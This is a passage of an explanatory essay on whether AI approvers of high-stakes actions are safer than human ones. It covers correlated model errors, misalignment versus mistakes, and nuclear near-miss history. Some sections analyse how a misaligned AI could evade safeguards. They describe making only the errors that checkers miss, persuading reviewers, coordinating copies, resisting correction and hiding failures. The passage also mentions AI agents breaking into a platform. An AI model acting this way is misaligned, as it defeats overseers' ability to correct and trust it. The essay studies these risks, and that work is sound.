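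They also had nine models mark the written answers of other models. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If one AI system checks another and both share the cause of a mistake, the check is likely to miss it.

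More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

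These figures allow a rough estimate of how often one model errs when another does. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the chance is 0.08 + (0.56 × 0.92), or about 60%, compared with 8% for independent models. That corresponds to a β of nearly 0.6. If the same β applied to the three approvals, three AI systems that each err 1 time in 1,000 would all err together about 6 times in 10,000. Three people who each err 1 time in 100 would all err together just as often if 6% of their errors had a common cause. However, β might be higher or lower for approving an irreversible act, which is a different task from choosing between two responses.

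Combining different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

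Variety can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six advanced ones, the models' errors became much less correlated, but the panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

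### How often people make the same mistakes

People who never speak to one another also make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

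Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the difficulty of a task can itself be a common cause of failure.

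*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

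Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the most extreme failures, which came from one bad program, but not the mistake that many programs shared.

People in organisations share much more information than Knight and Leveson's programmers, who worked separately. Three engineers who read the same broken pressure gauge will all be wrong, however careful they are, and any officer who relied on the false report about the Chinese ship would have been wrong for the same reason. Conversation can add to the problem, since even seeing other people's predictions can make a group's opinions less varied and its combined estimate less accurate, according to research reviewed in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026).

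Expertise does not guarantee independence either. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed mathematically in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the example of ten similar experts whose opinions may be worth those of two or three independent ones. Nuclear engineers have long allowed for dependence. The 1975 reactor study did not treat plant operators' errors as independent, because doing so can produce unrealistically small probabilities of failure.

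### Putting people and AI on the same scale

Few researchers have measured shared errors in people and AI on the same material. Kohli (2026) did so in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using questions about whether one statement supports or contradicts another, or which of two explanations is more plausible. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions from each of three collections. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

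The comparison uses a formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a given panel:

Effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In one collection r was 0.39 for the models, so nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The range over the three collections was 2.2 to 2.5. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time in that collection, whereas independent models would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

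Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. Putting these figures back into the formula gives correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 for people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The human figures are rough because Kohli drew the answers from a common pool instead of following individuals, and because the people had set the standard of correctness themselves.

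Spiro's figures for forecasting suggest a wider gap. The errors of three older models had a correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, even among forecasters who reason independently, because a surprising event tends to make them all wrong in the same direction.

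On Kohli's figures, the models' errors were two to five times as correlated as people's. This disadvantage is smaller than the tenfold difference in error rates in the example of the three approvals. When errors are rare, the correlation is roughly equal to β, so the AI approvers would still be safer than the human ones. Once 10% of human errors have a common cause, three identical copies of a model with a tenth of the human error rate do no worse than three people. At 10%, both groups fail about once in a thousand times. Critics of AI who assume that human approvers err independently therefore overestimate how reliable those approvers are as a group.

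But this defence of AI holds only if its error rate is much lower and the correlations stay the same for the rare failures that matter most. Butler and Finelli explain why testing may never confirm the correlations. They consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs. The system runs all three every second and fails if two or more are wrong. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

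Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes about as many test runs as showing that the whole system almost never fails. Nobody will have that many realistic trials of an act that could end in an existential catastrophe, whether the approvers are people or machines. Designers can still look for causes of shared error, such as reliance on the same instrument, briefing or training data, and remove those they find, but they will not know how many they have missed.

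## How greater capability changes what a failure can do

The approvers and programs in these calculations were all working on the right task and sometimes failed at it. The main objection to a human baseline is that the most dangerous AI failures may be of a different kind. A system could acquire the wrong aim and pursue it well, and the skill that keeps its error rate low would then make the damage worse.

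### Mistakes and misalignment

Google DeepMind plans for the two kinds of failure separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company hopes to keep AI from significantly harming humanity. The plan covers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

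Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment by whether the AI system knew that its outputs would cause harm its developer did not intend. An AI agent running a power grid would be making a mistake if it overloaded a transmission line and caused a power cut because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. A misaligned system might give confident answers that pass human checks even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias that a system picked up in training, so applying the distinction doesn't require deciding whether machines have beliefs.

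Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes because a mistake involves no adversary trying to get around safeguards such as circuit breakers. Testing and similar practices have already made it extremely unlikely that a human mistake will do severe harm, and they see no reason why these practices should work less well on AI mistakes. They concede that such harm is rare partly because they set a high threshold for calling harm severe. They recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking the safety of each action before it takes effect, and releasing systems in stages. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan.

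DeepMind concedes a good deal to the substitution argument by using the human record as a guide to AI mistakes. But the concession depends on keeping AI away from extreme stakes and making it more capable. A military that puts AI into its nuclear command has given up the first safeguard, and the second helps only if the system's aims are right.

### How danger can rise while errors fall

A simple sum separates the two sources of harm:

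Expected harm = M + q × s × L.

M is the expected harm from mistakes. The rest is the expected harm from misalignment, where q is the chance that the system has a seriously harmful aim and acts on it, s is the chance that it succeeds, and L is the loss if it does.

Suppose a weak system's mistakes cause 1,000 units of harm a year. It also has a 1% chance of acting on a harmful aim, with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding if it does, and success would cause 20 million units of harm. Misalignment then adds 0.01 × 0.000001 × 20,000,000, or 0.2 units of expected harm, which nobody would notice. Its successor makes a tenth as many mistakes, causing 100 units of harm, and its developers have halved the chance of it acting on a harmful aim to 0.5%. But the successor is capable enough to succeed one time in ten, so misalignment now adds 0.005 × 0.1 × 20,000,000, or 10,000 units. Its total expected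 harm is about ten times as high as the weak system's, even though it is better by every measure a buyer would normally check.

These numbers are invented, and different ones would give the opposite result. If developers could also cut q by a factor of a million, greater ability would make the system safer overall. The calculation only shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks that a falling error rate means falling danger has to believe either that q is falling at least as fast as s is rising, or that s will stay tiny however able the systems become. A comparison with human mistakes supports neither belief, because it is evidence only about M.

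### What an able system could do with a wrong aim

Several features of AI systems could raise s well above anything in the human record, and some of them make mistakes worse too.

At the same error rate, a faster system can do more harm because it makes more errors before anyone notices. A benefits clerk who misreads a rule may wrongly refuse 50 claims a day, and a supervisor who reviews complaints each Friday will find 250 bad decisions. A program that applies the rule in the same wrong way could refuse every claim in the country before Friday. Deliberate harm leaves even less time to respond, since a supervisor can interrupt a plan only by noticing its steps before they are finished. Shah and colleagues accept that people alone will not be able to oversee sufficiently powerful systems working at machine speed and scale, so they intend to use AI to help.

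Copying a model changes how bad aims are distributed across a workforce. If one employee in 10,000 would sabotage their employer given the chance, a firm with 10,000 staff should expect one saboteur, surrounded by 9,999 people who would try to stop them. Suppose the firm instead used 10,000 copies of one model, with a one-in-10,000 chance that training had given the model a saboteur's aim. The expected number of saboteurs would still be one, but there would be a small chance that all 10,000 copies were saboteurs, and otherwise there would be none. This is another form of correlated failure, in which the copies share an aim rather than an error.

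Coordination is hard for human plotters because they have to find one another, agree on who gets what and trust everyone to keep quiet. Copies of an AI system with the same aim could skip most of this. Agents from OpenAI had no difficulty working together when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But copies with different instructions may work against each other, and any plan to have one AI system oversee another depends on this.

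The usual way of rating a safeguard is unreliable against a system that is good at planning. If a pharmacist misses one prescribing error in ten, that rate describes errors that occur more or less at random. A system that intended harm could learn which errors the pharmacist misses and make only those, or wait until the pharmacist was busy. A sufficiently persuasive system could even get the pharmacist to approve a prescription that had already aroused suspicion. The chance that nobody catches a failure would then depend on the system's abilities as well as the safeguard.

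Resistance to correction may matter most. A doctor who accidentally prescribes the wrong drug usually wants to hear about it, and human institutions learn from their errors largely because most people in them are willing to be corrected. An AI system with an unintended aim could have a reason to resist correction, because it would achieve less of that aim afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that staying in operation and gaining resources or freedom of action can help with many objectives, so a system might seek them without any hostility towards people. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. If a system did resist correction, a low rate of reported problems could mean that it was hiding them.

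People can also do harm deliberately, and more capable people are better at planning it, persuading others and covering their tracks. The human comparison for misalignment is therefore treachery rather than error. We wouldn't judge the risk of embezzlement from how often honest bookkeepers make arithmetic mistakes. Shah and colleagues make the same comparison when they recommend treating an AI system as an "untrusted insider", a computer security term for someone inside an organisation who might betray it. The security measures they describe, such as monitoring and limits on access, are designed for an insider who may be actively looking for ways around them.

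### Baselines that expire

Even a comparison limited to mistakes goes out of date, because AI changes much faster than people do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, the models would improve during a two-year trial that began now about as much as they would have in four years at the earlier rate, so the trial's results would describe outdated systems.

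The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's own help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. It is also unclear how far the finding extends to messier work without definite answers, which includes most of the decisions that could lead to a catastrophe.

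Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Naive extrapolations often fail, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

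According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

An out-of-date error rate usually makes a newer system look less reliable than it is, because the newer system makes fewer mistakes. With misalignment, an old record can instead lead people to underestimate the risk. A long record of harmless behaviour may come from models that could not have done much harm whatever their aims were, and people then trust their successors because of that record, even though the successors can do more harm.

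### Whether failures would be random

All of this assumes that a misaligned system would pursue its aim consistently. People often forget what they were doing, change their minds or undermine their own efforts, and perhaps AI systems will too.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea in research that began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and looked at how its failures varied. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, which statisticians call bias. A model whose answers scatter has a random error, called variance. The two add up:

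Error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues then calculated how much of the error was random, a share they call error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

A score of 0 means that every failure is consistent, and a score close to 1 means that nearly all the failures are random. If a model passes a pass-or-fail test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The score is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, so it is also the chance that a second attempt would succeed after the first had failed. A retry usually succeeds when the score is 0.9 and usually fails when it is 0.1.

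The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which allowed a comparison of sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions and 500 real software problems, on which an agent could exchange up to 250 messages and work for up to an hour. Other questions covered safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one safety question, chosen because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time.

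The clearest result was that the random share of models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. This held for every model and type of task. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but a substantially larger share of their errors was random.

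Size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became less random, while those on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

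Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged, up to 32, and left the bias unchanged. But an agent acting in the world often can't average 32 attempts, because the first one has already changed something.

### Industrial accidents instead of plots

If failures stay mostly random, Hägele and colleagues expect AI disasters to look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

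Randomness makes a plot less likely to succeed because a plot needs many steps that all serve the same end. If a takeover takes 50 steps and one lapse ruins it, a system that stays on course with probability 0.9 at each step succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a probability of 0.999 at each step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. In the earlier sum, incoherence keeps s low even when q is high.

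The human baseline would be more useful if AI failures were mostly random errors. Industrial safety has long dealt with tired operators and misread gauges, and its alarms, barriers and second checks do not depend on guessing anyone's motives. Repeating a task also catches random errors more easily than errors shared across every attempt. The comparison would still be incomplete, since an AI accident could unfold faster than a human one and in many places at once. An accidental failure can also do as much damage as a deliberate one.

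Other research gives this picture mixed support. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined agents from 11 model families and found that capable agents sometimes fail because they drift away from the steps that usually work. The drift builds gradually rather than starting with one early blunder. But on tasks that a model always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path, which looks more like bias. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covered 8,000 runs and found that the most accurate agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most consistent. It used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, compared with 4.2 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 70B. Some agents also repeatedly committed to the same wrong answer. Consistency of actions and error-incoherence are different measures, but these results give little reason to expect more capable agents to be more scattered.

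### Criticisms of the hot-mess study

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the study's central measure, error-incoherence. It is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can be high when there is hardly any error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is random, yet it almost never fails, and it would presumably be very good at carrying out a long plan. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. In the 50-step example, the one-in-ten chance of a lapse at each step protects people, and error-incoherence doesn't measure that chance.

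RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a wrong aim. The small models in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they were bad at finding it. Their bias was not misalignment in any worrying sense, so its decline in larger models is weak evidence about a superintelligence's aims. And the study could not have detected a system that behaved well in tests while concealing a different aim, because the system's answers would have shown no bias.

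The evidence on model size is weaker than the first version of the study suggested. According to RobertM, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Even the finding about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. On some questions, a short chain of reasoning can justify only the obvious answer, while a long one can make several answers look plausible. The model's answers would then vary because of the question, not because the model tends to lose track of its reasoning.

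One of the researchers agreed with some of these points and said they would revise the work. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied, and acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and the researchers now describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent in their summary.

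Perhaps the most important qualification comes from the paper itself. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed that training had rewarded the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, which is the case people fear when they talk about misalignment, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink with greater capability. The research also dates from summer 2025, and developers have since worked hard to make agents reliable over longer tasks. The study is good evidence that long tasks made the tested models' failures more random, but it does not justify much confidence that later systems will be too inconsistent to pursue a harmful aim.

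### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a different part of the argument. They argue that the main concern should be power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence does not automatically bring it. A brilliant adviser without money, keys or authority can do very little. A system's power depends on what people let it reach, and they can restrict its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it.

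Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at the tasks that matter most for gaining power. Chess rewards calculation, so machines could pass human champions easily. Performance at forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests may have a much lower ceiling, and trained people with good tools may already be close to it. They expect AI to spread slowly through dangerous fields, where a system has to prove itself on small decisions before anyone trusts it with large ones. On this view, s stays low because new systems, like new employees, aren't given the authority to do much damage.

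Sienicki and Sienicki are far more concerned about existential risk, but they agree that capability alone does not establish it. For an AI acting on its own, they look for a combination that includes autonomy, access to outside systems and weak safeguards. In reply to the idea that people will keep hold of power, they describe how people might give it away. The more capable a system is, the more reason institutions have to delegate decisions to it, and they could keep delegating until they had no realistic way of taking those decisions back. This could happen without an attack or even a crisis.

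Testing a system on small decisions first is a sensible way to guard against mistakes, because a system that makes mistakes with small sums will probably make them with large ones. It works less well against a system that behaves differently when the stakes are higher. Some embezzlers, for example, had long, spotless records before they stole. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability becomes dangerous only through access. But safety then depends on people continuing to refuse access to systems that seem to deserve it, even while their competitors grant it.

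### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND asked how anyone could bring about human extinction. They concluded that it would be extremely difficult, mainly because people are numerous, widely scattered and adaptable.

Nuclear war looked the least likely of the three routes to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system could fire every warhead in the world, the blasts, the fallout and the cooling of the climate would probably leave survivors. A pathogen could also leave survivors. If it infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them, some 800,000 people would remain, and in practice many would isolate themselves long before it reached them. Malicious geoengineering might in principle make the planet uninhabitable through gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, but an attacker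 would have to make them on an industrial scale without being stopped.

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI system could pose a threat of extinction only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled key physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping while it avoided detection, and kept itself running after its human maintainers were gone. An ordinary mistake could hardly meet all four conditions, which supports Shah and colleagues' decision to worry less about mistakes.

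Sienicki and Sienicki accept that extinction needs its own argument. A financial collapse or a regional war does not lead to it by default, and evidence for one step in a chain of disasters is not evidence for the next. But a permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe, as would a plague that left 800,000 survivors who could never rebuild. The obstacles RAND describes count most strongly against Hubinger's claim that AI could kill all humans, and much less against the broader risk in the survey of AI researchers.

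Another reply is that a superintelligence might find a route to extinction that no RAND researcher thought of. This is possible, but it is a poor argument on its own, because someone could make it whatever the researchers had found. It does give some reason not to treat the study as proof of safety. Vermeer and his colleagues did not treat it that way, and could not rule out extinction by pathogens or geoengineering.

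### Very capable systems also err

The remaining objection is that ability never removes error. Brilliant people lose keys and misjudge their enemies, and a single careless letter has exposed many able plotters. A takeover would be a long, unrehearsed project against opponents who would react, so even a superintelligence might get something wrong. Its failure would warn people, who could respond before a second attempt.

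If this is right, misaligned systems would usually reveal themselves while they were still too weak to win. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that AI abilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, so that developers can discover flawed assumptions by testing each generation. But they place no limit on how quickly abilities could grow in calendar time, and a warning that arrives a week before the next generation may be of little use.

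Copying also makes individual failures less reassuring. The easily distracted system in the 50-step example had about a 0.5% chance of success. If 1,000 copies tried independently and nobody reacted to the failures, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99%. The risk depends on how people react. If the first failed attempt led them to shut down every copy, the risk would stay close to 0.5%, so even a clumsy and expensive response would be very valuable. If the first few hundred failures looked like ordinary software faults, engineers would fix the faults and leave the system's aim unchanged.

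## What the record of nuclear near misses shows

The best evidence for the survival argument comes from the history of nuclear weapons. Rival governments have been able to attack each other with nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The people in charge of these weapons have often been tired, frightened or badly informed, yet nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other.

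A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster if nothing had stopped it. The three below are among the best documented, although witnesses and historians still disagree about important parts of each.

### A Soviet submarine, October 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, where the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British policy institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) put the number at three and add that, if attacked, the crews could fire without asking Moscow. The crews also had to cope with extreme heat and equipment that kept breaking down (National Security Archive, 2012).

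American forces blockading Cuba were hunting the submarines and dropping practice depth charges to make them surface. The United States had told Moscow about these charges, but nobody had told the submarine commanders.

On the night of 27 October one of the submarines, B-59, surfaced with exhausted batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Arkhipov later said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, fired more than 300 shells and blinded Savitsky with searchlights, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path.

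Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said Savitsky thought war had broken out. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But he couldn't get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. By Arkhipov's account, it became clear after a couple of minutes that the aircraft was firing past the submarine.

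Ketov was not aboard B-59, and neither he nor the three crew members who support his story witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky died without giving a public account. In his only public statement, in 1997, Arkhipov didn't mention his own part and presented the dive as something the captain could have ordered. The submarine's radio intercept officer gave a different account, in which Savitsky lost his temper underwater as the depth charges went off, and Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for instructions. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes that in some accounts the submarine never came close to firing. In most versions Arkhipov calmed a frightened captain, but it is unclear from them how much he prevented.

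### The NORAD alarm, November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. One of the centres belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. A simulated attack meant for testing had appeared on the live warning display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

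Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without him. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded to his superior in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but within a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

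Six minutes was quick, but officials thought a president might have only three to seven minutes in which to order retaliation.

The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow ended up in the live display. NORAD's commander couldn't say whether a person, a computer or both was at fault, and engineers could not reproduce the failure exactly.

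Accounts also differ on how far the alarm went. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile and bomber crews did go on alert. A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

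The best-known part of the story can't have happened during this alarm, which began just before nine. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, when another false alarm did occur at about that hour. Odom had also received a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about a single missile supposedly launched off Oregon. He wondered how to spend the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

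Brown assured Carter that new rules for the test computer had made another such incident impossible. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents began putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Screens showed 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The new rules had addressed only one cause of false alarms. Brown then warned Carter to expect more false alarms from unrelated faults, and said they would have to rely on the people reading the data.

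### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983. A computer analysed signals from satellites watching for American missile launches. A siren sounded, and the screen showed a launch alert rated at the highest level of reliability. Four more alerts followed.

Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that his instructions were to rely on the computer and report an attack without delay, though he had no fixed time limit. But a separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. He also found the alert suspiciously clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure one could in the circumstances. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. A real attack would have produced its first explosions within minutes, so when nothing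 had happened after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50 and said that any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

Petrov was one of several barriers to a Soviet launch. The BBC describes retaliation as almost certain had he confirmed the attack, which is doubtful. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's base and a decision to launch. Soviet forces at the time also planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. A satellite warning might have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command to ready the missiles, but the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching them. Petrov still deserves credit for his judgement, because he could not know what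 his superiors would do, but popular versions of the story leave out the other barriers.

### Counting and modelling near misses

Lewis and colleagues collected 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which, in their judgement, someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of a misunderstanding. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate manoeuvring had driven it. They warn that the list may be only the visible part of an iceberg, that other interpretations are possible, and that open governments will appear more accident-prone than secretive ones. Their conclusion is that the world has been lucky. (A later Chatham House list by Lewis and Aghlani (2016), *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, has 12 cases.)

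Three of the 13 cases come from the Cuban missile crisis, so the list doesn't amount to 13 separate tests of human judgement.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the organisations that handled nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he regards the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which a complex system will produce from time to time however hard its staff try to prevent them. He also thinks defence officials learned too little from them, because blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician was easier than questioning the system's design.

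Baum and colleagues assembled a larger set of 60 incidents and sorted the possible routes to nuclear war into 14 scenarios. These fall into two groups. A state might knowingly strike first, or it might wrongly believe that it was already under attack and "retaliate". The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

The rate of nuclear war is the sum of two rates. The first is the rate of threats multiplied by the chance that a threat leads to a first strike. The second is the rate of false beliefs multiplied by the chance that a false belief leads to a launch.

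They did not put numbers into this equation, because they thought the results would be largely guesswork. An earlier model by Martin Hellman, which they describe, gives an idea of the problem. Hellman estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the Cuban one would end in full-scale nuclear war by multiplying four numbers:

- the rate of events that could start such a crisis, 0.06 a year
- the chance that one of them becomes a crisis, 0.33
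- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, 0.1 to 0.5
- the chance that this use escalates to full-scale war, 0.1 to 0.5

The result is about 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. The whole range comes from the last two numbers, which are not based on any historical record. The first two come from history, though the rate is based on only three events.

A long list of near misses can seem to prove that nuclear war is likely, or that people are very good at preventing it. The count alone supports neither conclusion. By the rule for clean test runs given earlier, which divides 3 by the number of trials, 60 incidents without a war would mean that each had at most about a 5% chance of causing one, at 95% confidence. Sixty incidents in 77 years is about 0.78 a year, and 0.78 × 5% is 3.9% a year. With 600 incidents, the limit for each would be ten times lower and there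 would be ten times as many of them, so the answer would still be 3.9%. (Strictly, one of the 60 incidents is the Second World War itself.)

To learn more, someone has to judge how close each incident came, and Baum and colleagues point out that experts disagree about this. Lewis and colleagues think several came very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais has argued that none has since 1945.

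### What 77 years can prove

Counting only the years gives the same limit. There was no nuclear war between nuclear powers in the 77 years from 1949 to 2026, and 3 ÷ 77 is about 3.9% a year.

The next table gives the chance of the same clean record under several possible levels of risk, assuming the risk is constant and the years are independent.

| True risk per year | Chance of 77 years without a war | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
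|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 98% |
| 7% | 0.4% | 99.9% |

The absence of nuclear war so far counts against the highest estimates of the risk. It is very hard to reconcile with a constant risk of 7% a year, the top of a range published in 2013. But a constant risk of 1% a year would have left a nearly 50% chance of no nuclear war so far, and it would make one more likely than not in the coming century.

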